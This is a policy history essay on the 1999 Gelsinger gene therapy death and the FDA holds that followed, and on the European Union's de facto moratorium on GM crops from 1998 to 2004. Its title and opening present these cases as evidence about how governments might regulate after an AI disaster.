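# What the gene therapy pause and Europe's GM crop moratorium suggest about regulation after an AI disaster

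## What was frozen, and who had the power to freeze it?

Governments sometimes pause a new technology after an accident or a public scare. Two such pauses in biotechnology, one American and one European, date from around 2000. Both offer some evidence about what governments might do if artificial intelligence (AI) caused serious, visible harm.

In September 1999 an 18-year-old named Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* describes his death as the first directly attributed to gene therapy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later halted the trials at the university institute responsible. The European Union approved almost no new genetically modified (GM) crops or foods between October 1998 and May 2004, although nobody had shown that a GM crop had harmed anyone. *U.S. vs. EU* (2005), the Pew Initiative on Food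 and Biotechnology's review of the trade dispute that followed, describes a general scientific consensus that the products posed no risk to food safety or the environment.

The official stop on gene therapy was narrow despite a death, while the one on GM crops, which had no proven harm, lasted more than five years and covered much of a continent. This is hard to square with the expectation that the reaction scales with the harm. Politics and public mood account for part of the difference. Another part comes from which officials had the power to refuse and what happened when they did nothing.

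### Gene therapy and GM crops

Some inherited diseases come from a single faulty gene that leaves the body short of a protein it needs. Gelsinger had a mild form of one such disease, a shortage of ornithine transcarbamylase, a liver enzyme that helps the body dispose of ammonia. In its simplest form, gene therapy gives the patient's cells a working copy of the gene. The Institute of Medicine's *Gene Transfer Research* (2014) calls the concept "disarmingly simple" but the practice far from simple.

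The main difficulty is getting the new gene into cells. Researchers usually load it into a carrier, called a vector, and most vectors are disabled viruses. The virus enters human cells much as it would in an ordinary infection and takes the new gene in with it. In Gelsinger's trial the vector was an adenovirus, from a family that includes some causes of the common cold. The team had deleted two of its genes so that it could not copy itself, and had added a working enzyme gene.

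Amy Patterson ran the biotechnology office at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research. A few months after the death, she described the state of the field to the US Senate in *Statement of Amy Patterson, M.D* (Patterson, 2000). More than 4,000 patients had taken part in gene therapy studies, and the NIH had registered 372 trials. Of these, 89 per cent were Phase I trials, which are small studies of safety, and only three had reached Phase III, which tests whether a treatment works. For that reason she preferred the term "gene transfer", which much of the literature uses. The known hazards she listed were that a disabled virus might keep some ability to cause disease, that the new gene might reach sperm or egg cells and pass to the patient's children, and that nobody could fully control where in the body's DNA it ended up. The FDA had not yet licensed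 any gene therapy for sale, so a freeze could only stop experiments.

GM crops were a commercial product. A GM crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, often by inserting a gene from an unrelated species. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2010), the main aim is to control weeds and insects. Some varieties survive a weedkiller that the farmer sprays on the field, and others produce their own insecticide. American farmers adopted them quickly. By 2004, GM varieties made up about 85 per cent of the soybeans and 45 per cent of the maize planted in the United States, according to the Pew Initiative. A European refusal therefore hurt American exporters, whose government could bring a trade case.

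European law defined a genetically modified organism (GMO) by how it was made. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) defines a GMO as an organism whose genetic material someone has changed by means other than mating or the natural reshuffling of genes. It exempts mutagenesis, an older technique in which breeders use radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations. Two plants with the same useful trait could therefore be regulated quite differently depending on how breeders had produced the trait.

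American crop policy was based on the product. The principle was to regulate a GM variety no differently from its conventional counterpart if the two were substantially the same, and agencies relied on existing laws. A new GM variety still needed federal clearance before farmers could plant it freely. Gene therapy, by contrast, had its own extra layer of review.

### Who could stop a gene therapy trial

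The FDA held most of the power over American gene therapy. Whoever runs a trial, the "sponsor", must apply to the agency before testing an unapproved drug in people. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014), the FDA then has 30 days to let a gene therapy study go ahead or put it on hold, whoever pays for it.

A clinical hold is an order that a human trial may not start or may not continue. The rule appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010). If the study has not begun, nobody may receive the drug. If it is under way, the sponsor may recruit no new subjects and should take existing patients off the drug, unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The grounds for holding a Phase I study include:

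- an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury to the subjects
- investigators who lack the training for the work
- misleading or seriously incomplete information for those investigators
- too little information for the agency to judge the risk

The FDA can also put a later-phase study on hold if its design plainly cannot answer the research question. The agency notes in guidance to applicants that a hold may be complete or partial.

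The director of the FDA division reviewing a study, or someone acting for that director, can impose a clinical hold by telephone. The order must identify the studies it covers and briefly give the reason, and the director must send a written explanation within 30 days. Unless patients face immediate and serious danger, the FDA is supposed to try to settle the problem with the sponsor before imposing a hold.

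To have a clinical hold lifted, the sponsor corrects the fault, or otherwise satisfies the agency, and asks for release. The FDA must answer a complete response from the sponsor within 30 days, but it may refuse. If every study under an application stays on hold for a year, the agency may mark the application inactive. The wider rules on experimental drugs were still in force in June 2026, according to *Investigational New Drug Application* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations.

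The NIH had a different kind of influence, which grew out of an earlier freeze. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one species into another. Some of them worried about what they might create and called a voluntary halt to the riskier experiments. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014), the NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in October 1974, scientists met at Asilomar in California the next year to discuss whether the halt should continue, and the NIH issued safety guidelines in 1976. The guidelines never became formal regulations, but an institution that took NIH money for any recombinant DNA work had to follow them in all such work or risk losing its funding.

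The RAC at first reviewed every proposed gene therapy trial and recommended approval or rejection to the NIH director. It had approved 149 by 1995. Most of the expected dangers had not appeared, and researchers complained of duplicate reviews, so the NIH cut the committee's role in stages. From 1995 it considered only novel proposals. In 1996 the NIH director proposed abolishing it but, after public resistance, removed only its power of approval, a change that took effect in October 1997.

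By the time Gelsinger died, the RAC could question a trial in public but not forbid it, while the FDA, which reviewed trials in private, could. Before a trial enrolled anyone, an ethics board and a biosafety committee at the research institution also had to approve it. The RAC's role has since shrunk considerably. In 2018 the FDA and NIH proposed to limit it further (Mezher, 2018, *FDA, NIH Look to Streamline Oversight of Gene Therapies*). According to NIH (2019), 1 per cent of proposals met its latest criteria for RAC review, compared with about 20 per cent historically.

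### Who could stop a GM crop

In Europe no single official could stop a GM crop, and no single official could approve one either. Directive 90/220 applied from October 1991 until October 2002, when the EU replaced it with a stricter law on the same general pattern. It spread the decision over several institutions. The Commission is the EU's executive, which drafts proposals and carries out decisions. The Council is made up of ministers from the member states. An application to sell a new GM crop went through these steps:

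1. The company applied to the national authority of the country where it first wanted to sell the product. The authority had 90 days either to reject the application or to send it to the Commission with a favourable opinion. The clock stopped while the authority waited for further information.
2. The Commission passed the file to the other member states. If none of them objected within 60 days, the first authority gave its written consent, and that consent held throughout the Community.
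3. If a state objected, and the national authorities could not settle the matter among themselves, the Commission put a draft decision to a committee of member-state representatives. They voted by qualified majority, a system that gives larger states more votes and demands well over half of the total.
4. If the committee did not back the draft, the Commission had to send a proposal to the Council, which also needed a qualified majority.
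5. If the Council had not acted after three months, the Commission was to adopt the proposal itself.

On paper, the procedure leaned towards approval because of its last step. A group of states with enough votes to prevent a qualified majority (a blocking minority) could delay a crop, but if the Council deadlocked, the Commission was supposed to approve it. The text did not provide for a general moratorium.

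Officials could still hold up an application at several points by not acting. The first authority had to forward the file. The Commission had to write a draft and bring it to the committee, and the directive set no deadline for that. Even after a favourable decision at European level, the first authority had to issue the written consent before anyone could sell the product.

According to Commission figures in Times Higher Education's *Question and Answers on the regulation of GMOs in the EU* (2004), the EU had authorised 18 GMOs since 1991 but none after October 1998, and 13 applications were still pending when the directive lapsed. The approved products included maize, oilseed rape, soybean and chicory, according to the European Commission's *State of play on GMO authorisations under EU law* (2004). Some were cleared for cultivation and others only for import, processing, feed or food.

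Individual governments had a separate power to restrict GMOs that had already been approved. Normally a member state could not obstruct their sale, but Article 16, the safeguard clause, let a state with "justifiable reasons" to think a product dangerous provisionally restrict or ban it on its own territory. The state had to tell the Commission and the other states why, and a European decision was due within three months. That deadline was evidently not strictly observed, since nine cases were still open in January 2004, involving Austria, Luxembourg, France, Greece, Germany and the United Kingdom. The EU's Scientific Committee on Plants had examined all nine and found that the evidence justified none of the bans.

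Field trials were simpler to approve, because each country's own authority decided on those within its borders. The minister Michael Meacher confirmed this for Britain in a written answer in Hansard (1999), the official record of Parliament. Foods made from GM crops came under a separate 1997 regulation. It required only notification for highly refined products, such as soya oil, that no longer contained any modified material and were substantially equivalent to the ordinary kind.

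The biggest difference between the two systems was the effect of inaction. An American trial that was already running continued until an official took responsibility for stopping it, in an order that named the studies and gave reasons. A new European crop stayed off the market until a whole chain of officials had approved it. Nobody had to take responsibility for blocking it, and the EU could later tell a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel that no moratorium had ever existed.

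### Kinds of freeze, and how to measure them

A freeze here means any period in which a technology's approvals, trials or use largely stop. It can come about in quite different ways.

The clearest kind of freeze is a formal order, such as a clinical hold. In 2003 the FDA temporarily stopped trials that used retroviral vectors (built from a different family of viruses than the vector Gelsinger received) in blood stem cells, then eased the restrictions later that year. Such an order has an author, a date and usually a stated reason.

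A de facto moratorium occurs when officials who have the power to approve something do not use it, although no law declares a halt. The European freeze on GM crops is the standard example. The WTO panel, as summarised in InforMEA's *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006), called it "general" because it covered every application then pending, and "de facto" because nobody had formally adopted it. The panel attributed the freeze to acts and omissions by five member states, the Commission, or both. Howse and Horn (2009), in *European Communities*, describe it as a political decision to give no more approvals until governments agreed on a more rigorous system.

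A chill is a fall in investment, research or applications that no regulator ordered. In one small example, the Pew Initiative found American soybean producers reluctant to introduce new GM varieties that Europe had not approved, since Europe bought a good part of their crop. No American regulator had told them to hold back. Chills are the hardest freezes to document, because a variety that a seed company never launches, or a trial that a scientist never proposes, leaves little trace. They are also hard to distinguish from an ordinary loss of interest in a technology that is not working very well.

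These freezes can all be compared by length and by strictness, meaning how much each one forbade and with what exceptions.

The length of Europe's moratorium depends on which dates are used. About five years and seven months passed between the last approval under the old directive, in October 1998, and the approval of Bt-11 sweetcorn in May 2004. The WTO panel found a moratorium of a little over four years, from June 1999 to August 2003, according to *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, an account by the US Trade Representative's office, which brought the case. In June 1999, groups of member states declared that they wanted stricter rules before any new approvals. In August 2003, the WTO set up the panel, so that date marks the end of the period the panel examined and doesn't show when the freeze ended.

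Both freezes were close to total within a limited scope. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab* reported that the hold at Pennsylvania covered Gelsinger's trial and seven other applications at the same institute. The field had 372 registered trials. The European freeze blocked almost all new approvals but, apart from the national bans, left old ones largely alone. Its effects on trade were uneven. The EU had approved one GM soybean before 1998, and American soybeans kept arriving. American maize sales to the EU had averaged about $300 million a year and fell to less than a tenth of that, because exporters could not easily separate the one approved GM variety they grew from the varieties Europe had not cleared.

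## What did regulators do after Jesse Gelsinger died?

The gene therapy freeze began with a small safety study at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn). Between 1997 and 1999, 18 adults with the liver enzyme shortage took part. The researchers wanted to learn how much of the modified virus people could tolerate. They wrote in the consent form, in bold type, that they did not expect the volunteers to benefit directly.

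### The trial and the death

James Wilson, who directed Penn's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, was the trial's official sponsor. According to Steinbrook, his team planned six groups of three or four volunteers and gave each group a higher dose than the last, from 2 billion to 600 billion virus particles per kilogram of body weight. Each volunteer had a single two-hour infusion through a tube in the artery that supplies the liver.

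The team first planned to treat newborns with the fatal form of the disease. It switched to adults with a mild form, partly on the advice of Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at Penn. Healthy adults could give better consent than the parents of a dying baby, and doctors would struggle to tell side effects from the disease in the baby. But the adults had little to gain from taking the risk. Some members of the RAC, the NIH's advisory committee, raised this in December 1995, before the committee approved the trial by 12 votes to 1 with 4 abstentions. Some also disliked sending so much virus straight into the liver's blood supply, so the team agreed to infuse it into the general bloodstream instead. In 1997 the FDA asked for a return to the liver route, and nobody told the RAC.

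Gelsinger was the eighteenth volunteer and the youngest. Only some of his cells carried the faulty gene, and diet and drugs usually kept his ammonia under control, though in December 1998 he had fallen into a coma and needed a ventilator. On 13 September 1999 he received about 38 trillion virus particles. He was the second person to get the highest dose, and the first had suffered no life-threatening effects.

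About 18 hours later he became confused and jaundiced, which had not happened to any of the other 17. He then developed uncontrolled clotting throughout his bloodstream, and his organs failed. He died on 17 September, 98 hours after the infusion. The autopsy and later studies pointed to a massive immune reaction to the virus. Pathologists found the virus in his spleen, lymph nodes and bone marrow as well as his liver, and an NIH review suggested that the dose had saturated the liver and spread to the rest of his body. Wilson's group later suspected that antibodies from an earlier infection had made the reaction worse, according to Distillations' *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019).

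### What the inspectors found, and Penn's reply

Penn halted the trial at once. In *Statement by William F. Raub* (2000), his Senate testimony for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), Raub said the FDA also put the trial on hold when it learned of the death. Few people knew about the death until *The Washington Post* reported it on 29 September. FDA inspectors examined the institute's records from 30 November 1999 to 19 January 2000.

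Regulators concluded that Gelsinger should not have received the infusion. The trial's rules required blood ammonia below 70 micromoles per litre. The FDA's *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceeding and Opportunity to Explain* (2000), a letter to Wilson, describes a male volunteer whose level was 114 three days before his infusion and 91 the day before. The agency removed the names, but the details match Gelsinger. The limit had originally been 50, and the team had raised it without listing the change for the ethics boards. Wilson had also agreed that a man would only go third in a dose group, because the disease tends to make men more fragile, but Gelsinger went second.

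Penn's institute answered the FDA on 14 February 2000 in a 28-page document, summarised in Penn Almanac's *Institute for Human Gene Therapy's Response to FDA* (2000). The institute argued that Gelsinger's ammonia level had not caused his death and that the FDA had never claimed it had. This seems right, since the medical evidence points to an immune reaction, but if the team had applied its own ammonia limit, he would not have had the infusion that day.

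The protocol required the researchers to halt the study if a single patient had a side effect of Grade III ("significant") or worse. In 2000 the FDA listed five unexplained earlier cases in which they had carried on. By 2002 it had cut the list to two, both involving liver damage. Wilson's reports to Penn's ethics board were also misleading. On 9 August 1999, five weeks before Gelsinger's infusion, he wrote to the board that "no serious adverse effects have occurred". The FDA counted six volunteers with Grade III reactions since the previous year's report.

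Penn admitted that data on two patients had reached the FDA late, in January 1999 instead of the previous October and November. But it pointed out that the FDA had the data for more than six months before August 1999, when the agency approved the dose group that included Gelsinger. This is the strongest part of Penn's defence, because the FDA knew about some of the worst reactions and let the trial go on.

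In October 1998 the researchers gave three monkeys very high doses of virus, but they never added the results to the volunteers' consent form. Two of the monkeys became so ill with the clotting disorder Gelsinger later developed that staff put them down, and the third had symptoms of it. Penn replied that the two that died had received a different product, meant for colorectal cancer, that the third was only mildly ill, and that all three had received about 17 times the trial's highest dose. A year later, in a letter of March 2001, Wilson acknowledged that the form should have included the monkey results, according to the FDA's *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002). He conceded the same about three other omissions, including a warning not to donate blood, sperm or eggs that he had told the FDA was already there.

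Wilson and Penn also had financial interests in the research. Wilson had helped found Genovo, which had the rights to market his discoveries. He and his family held 30 per cent of its shares, Penn held 3.2 per cent, and Genovo gave the institute more than $4 million a year. The consent form mentioned these interests in one sentence, without amounts. Steinbrook found no evidence that the interests had anything to do with the death, but they left Wilson and Penn unable to convincingly rebut the charge that they had acted for profit. When another company agreed to buy Genovo in August 2000, Wilson stood to receive stock then worth about $13.5 million.

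### The hold on the whole institute

On 21 January 2000, two days after the inspection ended, the FDA extended its hold from Gelsinger's trial to all eight of the institute's applications. In its letter, the FDA (2000) explained that the poor oversight it had found in one study raised concern about the others. The letter contained no finding about the safety of the virus and no mention of Gelsinger's death. To have the hold lifted, the institute had to submit a monitoring plan naming each responsible person. It also had to certify that every study complied with the rules, or else list the faults and how it had fixed them.

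The NIH's Office for Protection from Research Risks had opened a separate investigation a few days earlier, Halim reported in *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle*. On 3 March the FDA rejected Penn's defence entirely and extended the hold indefinitely, according to BioCentury's *FDA blisters U Penn researchers* (2000).

Penn at first tried to reopen the programme. But in April an outside panel appointed by the university's president questioned whether Penn should have a whole institute devoted to gene therapy, and in May Penn announced that the institute would stop running human trials. The institute closed in the summer of 2002. The FDA's hold was conditional, and Penn could in principle have met the conditions, but the university chose to end the institute's human trials permanently.

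### Side effects that nobody had reported to the NIH

Soon after Gelsinger's death, the NIH asked every registered researcher who used adenovirus vectors to send it safety data. Once the replies came in, the agency had 691 reports of serious adverse events, meaning deaths, hospital stays and similar harms, according to California Healthline's *Reports Disclose 691 Deaths and Illnesses*. Only 39 of them, or 5.6 per cent, had arrived on time, and the NIH had never seen the other 652.

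These figures count events, and one very sick patient can have several, but Distillations described them as 691 volunteers who had died or fallen ill. The NIH also required researchers to report any serious event during a trial, whether or not the treatment had caused it, and many of the patients had advanced cancer. Patterson told the Senate that most of the events were caused by the patients' underlying disease or by other drugs such as chemotherapy, or were known effects of some vectors, such as fever.

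More importantly, researchers had generally sent these reports to the FDA, which had the power to stop a trial. Raub testified that a joint FDA and NIH analysis had found the reports appropriate and timely, although the FDA's complaints about Penn show at least one exception.

Even so, the gap mattered because the NIH was the agency that would have made the reports public. The FDA had to keep most of what sponsors sent it confidential, and its commissioner had to make a special decision on 1 December 1999 to release summary data from the Penn trial. Outside scientists, ethics boards and prospective volunteers therefore had no good way to spot a pattern across trials. Some of the missing reports were alarming. Steinbrook describes a cancer trial at another medical centre that had stopped in June 1999 after three of its first six patients died. He also mentions two deaths in trials at a third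 institution that the NIH had not heard about promptly.

### The hearing, the new rules and the settlements

A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on 2 February 2000. Gelsinger's father, Paul, testified that he and his son had given consent but that "in no way was it informed". He had defended the doctors for months, until a public RAC meeting in December, where he learned that the treatment had never worked in a human being. The subcommittee's chairman, Senator Bill Frist, called the protection system a "multisystem failure", according to California Healthline's *Senate Hearing Investigates Violations*.

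The federal government then changed its oversight of gene therapy, and of medical research more widely:

- On 6 March 2000 the FDA asked every gene therapy sponsor for a list of all the products and cell and virus stocks it had ever made for studies. Sponsors had three months to reply.
- On 7 March HHS announced that gene therapy sponsors would have to submit their plans for monitoring trials to the FDA. It also announced a series of public safety meetings.
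- On 23 May the HHS secretary, Donna Shalala, announced measures for all medical research. Scientists with NIH funding would need training in research ethics, and institutions would have to audit their consent records. Researchers would have to ask volunteers for fresh written consent after a death or other event that might change their minds. Small early trials would need monitoring plans that the NIH had reviewed.
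- In March 2004 the FDA and NIH opened a public online database of gene therapy trials, through which researchers could also report adverse events.

Most of these measures were guidance, conditions of funding or closer enforcement of existing rules. HHS wanted a law allowing the FDA to fine researchers up to $250,000 and institutions up to $1 million for repeated violations. But according to Steinbrook, by 2007 Congress had passed no legislation to better protect research volunteers, and there were no new federal regulations.

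The NIH also considered whether to give the RAC back its power to approve trials. In the NIH's *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000), a working group instead recommended that nobody enter a trial until the RAC had finished its review. At the time, a trial could start before the RAC had discussed it. In December 2000 the NIH proposed requiring fewer reports of adverse events. As BIO, the biotechnology industry's trade association, described the proposal, researchers would report only unexpected events that the treatment might have caused, on the FDA's timetable. Officials seem to have concluded from the 652 late reports that the old rule was unworkable as well as widely ignored.

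The penalties took much longer. The Gelsinger family sued in September 2000 and settled that November for an undisclosed sum. That month the FDA also began proceedings to bar Wilson from research with experimental drugs, a step it rarely takes. The case ended in February 2005 in civil settlements with the Justice Department, according to Penn Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005). Penn paid $517,496, and the Children's National Medical Center in Washington, where one of the researchers worked, paid $514,622. Wilson agreed not to sponsor any FDA-regulated trial for five years and to do other human research only under supervision. He had done no human research since January 2000, so he was kept from unrestricted work with human volunteers for about ten years. Two colleagues accepted lighter limits for three years. None of them admitted the government's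 allegations.

### What stopped and what did not

The FDA imposed several holds on gene therapy trials in the months after Gelsinger's death, some for unrelated reasons. The record does not support the common claim that all American gene therapy trials halted for a time.

| When | What the FDA put on hold | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| September 1999 | Gelsinger's trial at Penn | His death |
| Autumn 1999 | Two Schering-Plough liver cancer trials | Methods similar to Penn's |
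| 21 January 2000 | All eight Penn institute applications, including Gelsinger's trial | Poor oversight in that trial |
| February 2000 | Three applications at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital and Baylor College of Medicine | Possible contamination with HIV and hepatitis C, which FDA tests then ruled out |
| February 2000 | Some trials at St. Elizabeth's Medical Center in Boston | No test for levels of the gene's product in patients' blood |

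The Schering-Plough holds come from California Healthline's *New Report Reveals Side Effects in Trials*, and the last two rows come from Raub. Together these holds covered 13 trials or applications, plus an unstated number in Boston. The NIH working group counted 206 active gene therapy applications at the FDA on 1 May 2000, so the holds probably affected fewer than one in ten of them.

Other evidence also suggests that regulators did not halt all gene therapy trials. About a quarter of the registered trials used adenovirus vectors. After the death, the RAC's working group reviewed more than 70 of these and recommended that they continue with greater caution. In March 2000 the RAC was considering new proposals to inject adenovirus into liver tumours, according to the NIH's *Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee Minutes of Meeting* (2000). At the same meeting, a member of the public proposed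 a moratorium on trials using viral vectors, except as a last resort for life-threatening illness. This would have been unnecessary if all trials had already been halted. The committee rejected the proposal, as BIO (2000) reported with approval.

Even at Penn, the FDA froze only the institute's trials, though the university had more than 3,900 studies involving human volunteers under way. My best guess is that people retelling the story gradually turned "all the institute's trials" into "all trials." The episode may still have discouraged other gene therapy research.

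### Did the death or the discoveries bring the penalties?

The dates suggest that the death prompted the regulatory response and that the discoveries determined how harsh it became. In the first ten weeks, the FDA put Gelsinger's trial and the two similar ones at Schering-Plough on hold, and the NIH collected safety data. This was a fairly narrow response to a possible danger in one method. Theodore Friedmann, a gene therapy scientist and RAC member, still called the death "another pothole in the road" in MIT Technology Review's *A Death in Philadelphia* (January 2000). A month later, after the inspectors had reported, Frist told the hearing that it was "not merely a pothole".

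The broader hold came four months after the death and two days after the inspection. In the cases that led to the later penalties, the FDA accused Wilson of six kinds of violation, such as misleading the ethics boards and failing to obtain proper consent, but did not accuse him of causing Gelsinger's death. The Justice Department's case concerned false statements made between July 1998 and September 1999. If Penn's records had been in order, the most likely outcome would have been a long hold on one trial and lower dose limits elsewhere.

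"Concealment" is a slightly imprecise word for what the inspectors found. The FDA alleged that Wilson had broken the rules "repeatedly and deliberately", but that allegation was never tested because the cases were settled. Wilson did concede that he had left important facts out of the consent form. Much of the worst data had reached the FDA, so the people who knew too little were mainly the volunteers and the ethics boards.

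It is harder to tell whether the wider reforms were a response to Gelsinger's death or to the misconduct, because publicity about the two came so close together. In late 1999, before the FDA had published any findings, President Clinton asked HHS for a plan to protect research volunteers. The NIH proposed new reporting rules on 22 November, eight days before the inspection began. But by then the press was already reporting problems at Penn, and the NIH had begun to learn how much it had not been told.

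The discoveries also depended on the death because the reports the FDA already had did not lead it to inspect the institute. It had Penn's late toxicity reports from January 1999, and in August it approved the highest dose.

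## Did one death stall gene therapy for a decade?

Many writers blame Gelsinger's death for a lost decade in gene therapy, but the number of new trials doesn't fit this story very well. In a typical example, Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* (2025), Tia Ghose writes that public and private funding dried up and the field stalled, but gives no figures. New trials fell by about a sixth in the year after the death, which still left more than in any year before 1999. The steeper fall came in 2002 and 2003 and overlapped with a second scare, when children in a French trial developed leukaemia.

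Working treatments did come slowly. The European Union did not approve its first gene therapy until 2012. But the treatments of 1999 mostly did not work, so approvals would probably have been a long way off even if Gelsinger had lived.

### New trials each year

*Gene therapy clinical trials worldwide 1989–2004* (Edelstein, Abedi and colleagues, 2004) used a database set up in 1997 for *The Journal of Gene Medicine*. By January 2004 it held 918 trials from 24 countries, two-thirds of them American. French officials supplied nothing, but the NIH published its list of trials, so the counts are most complete and reliable for the United States, where Gelsinger died.

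| Year | New trials worldwide | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 66 | |
| 1996 | 51 | |
| 1997 | 79 | |
| 1998 | 64 | |
| 1999 | 113 | Gelsinger dies in September |
| 2000 | 94 | FDA holds all the Penn institute's trials |
| 2001 | 96 | |
| 2002 | 76 | First French leukaemia |
| 2003 | 53 | FDA holds 27 more trials after a second leukaemia |

The size of the dip depends on the baseline. New trials fell 17 per cent from their 1999 peak by 2000 and 53 per cent by 2003. If researchers had kept starting trials at the 1999 rate, there would have been about 130 more from 2000 to 2003. But 1999 was an exceptional year, with 77 per cent more new trials than 1998. Compared with the 1997 to 1999 average of about 85 a year, the shortfall over the same four years was only 22 trials. That figure probably understates the loss, since the field had been growing.

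*Gene therapies development* (Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues, 2017) covers later years using an updated version of the same database. It counts 117 trials in 1999, a number not exceeded until 2008, when there were 120. By that measure, the setback did last about nine years. The count dropped between 2009 and 2012, then reached a record 163 in 2015.

Between January 2004 and 2012, however, researchers appear to have started an average of roughly 110 new trials a year, close to the 1999 record. Hanna and colleagues' totals imply that about 1,800 trials had begun before 2012, some 900 more than Edelstein and colleagues had found by January 2004. The true average is probably a little lower, because the later total also includes older trials that the first count missed. Even so, researchers were starting many trials for most of the period in which the field is said to have stalled.

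American records support the same conclusion. The NIH had registered 372 trials by early 2000 and had 569 on file by June 2003, according to its *RAC minutes* (2003). In just over three years, researchers added more than half as many trials as in the entire previous decade.

There is much less evidence on company investment. Hanna and colleagues suggest that Europe's first approval revived investors' enthusiasm, but they infer this from the rise in trials, without investment figures. Scrip's *Gene Therapies* tracked the number of gene therapies in active development, which fell slightly between 2009 and 2011 and again between 2012 and 2013, then grew by 37 per cent between 2014 and 2015 and by 47 per cent the following year. Gelsinger's death is an unlikely cause of the two small declines, which came at least ten years later. Investment could still have collapsed around 2000, but that claim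 needs figures, which its supporters rarely give.

Starting a trial is also only an early step towards a treatment. In January 2004 only 24 of the 918 trials had got beyond Phase II, and by 2015 the share was still only about 5 per cent. Europe's 2012 approval was for Glybera, which treats a rare inherited disorder of fat metabolism. By the time Hanna and colleagues wrote, the EU had approved three gene therapies and the United States one. The total had reached 55 by the end of 2024, according to *The Era of Gene Therapy*.

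This long wait is the best evidence that Gelsinger's death stalled gene therapy for a decade. But almost no American trial had reached Phase III when he died, so few products could have been close to approval.

### Treatments that did not yet work

Gene therapy had a poor record before 1999, and critics had already pointed this out. By 2004 researchers had run 90 trials for diseases caused by a single faulty gene, a third of them for cystic fibrosis. Edelstein and colleagues found lasting, meaningful benefit in only one group of these diseases, the severe combined immunodeficiencies (SCID), in which a child is born without a working immune system. In most of the other trials, patients' cells made the new protein only temporarily or not at all, and the patients got no obvious benefit.

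James Wilson, who ran the Penn trial, later gave this kind of explanation. In an interview for Scientific American's *Gene therapy* (2009), he called the death "a precipitating event" but said the field "was just going to encounter a difficult time". He thought he and other scientists had been so taken with the simplicity of the idea that they had not noticed how little they knew. Wilson had an obvious motive for saying the fall was inevitable, but in the same interview he apologised repeatedly and said that, knowing what he now knew, he would not have gone ahead.

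The trial results support Wilson's explanation, but the timing fits it poorly. If disappointment alone had caused the slump, new trials should have been levelling off by 1999. Instead they hit a record, so researchers, at least, had not lost heart before Gelsinger died.

Edelstein and colleagues blame the slowdown on the death, the leukaemias and the holds that followed. Hanna and colleagues also blame reports of harm for the drops in the yearly counts. Both papers rely on the order of events, which is weak evidence when several things went wrong within four years.

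The death could also have had a delayed effect. Scientists need time to plan and fund a trial, so many of the trials that began in 2000 and 2001 were probably well advanced before September 1999, and any damage would show up around 2002. New trials did fall that year, from 96 to 76. The leukaemias cannot explain most of that fall, because the first did not come to light until late summer. A delayed reaction to the death and the field's weak results are both plausible causes, and the yearly totals cannot separate them. The drop to 53 in 2003 is easier to explain, because by then regulators in several countries had stopped trials.

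### The leukaemias in the French trial

The French trial was the field's first clear success. Alain Fischer's team at the Necker children's hospital in Paris treated boys with X-linked SCID, sometimes called "bubble boy disease", who lack a working copy of a gene that immune cells need to develop. The team took blood-forming stem cells from each boy's bone marrow, used a retrovirus to add the gene, and put the cells back. Unlike the adenovirus given to Gelsinger, a retrovirus inserts the gene permanently into the cell's own DNA, so every descendant of that cell inherits it. Nine of the 11 children gained a working immune system.

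Permanent insertion was also the source of the danger. According to NIH's *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee* (2003), two of the boys, who had been the youngest and healthiest in the trial, developed leukaemia almost three years after treatment. In both, the virus had inserted itself in or near a gene called *LMO2* and switched it on abnormally, and the affected cells had multiplied out of control.

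Christof von Kalle, who analysed the boys' cells, estimated that only about one insertion in 100,000 would land in the dangerous region. But each child had received millions of altered cells, and some may have received 500 to 1,000 with an insertion there. Since most of the children had not developed leukaemia, something else probably had to go wrong as well. One possible factor was the added gene, which helps immune cells grow.

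Scientists had known about this risk in theory but thought it was low. Donald Kohn, a gene therapy researcher in Los Angeles, told *The New York Times* that perhaps 40 or 50 American trials had used retroviruses in blood stem cells, with more than 100 patients and no such cancer (Pollack, 2003, *Gene Therapy Trials Halted*). But most of those trials had had little or no success. Kohn suggested that gene transfer might have become more efficient, which would mean that the cancers appeared partly because the treatment had begun to work.

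Three more boys later developed leukaemia. According to *Gammaretroviral Vectors*, the trials in Paris and London together treated 20 boys, of whom 17 improved and five developed leukaemia. *Current Advances in Retroviral Gene Therapy* puts four of the five in France and one in Britain.

### The hold of 2003

When the first leukaemia came to light in 2002, the FDA put three American SCID trials on hold. Its outside advisers met on 10 October and recommended letting the trials restart with new consent forms and monitoring for early signs of leukaemia. The trials had not yet restarted when the FDA learned of the second case. On 14 January 2003, after about a month of study, it put on hold 27 more trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells, whatever disease they were meant to treat.

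Pollack called this the largest such action the agency had taken on gene therapy. The 30 trials were about 15 per cent of the 200 then under way and half of the 60 that used retroviruses. In the months after Gelsinger's death, the FDA is known to have held 13 trials or applications, fewer than half as many. Nobody in an American trial had developed leukaemia. Philip Noguchi, the FDA official in charge, said there was "no evidence that the subjects in these 27 trials are actually at risk".

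The order allowed exceptions from the start. CBS News reported that the FDA would consider letting a trial restart if it offered the only option to people with a life-threatening illness. The agency had also scheduled an early review by its advisers for 28 February.

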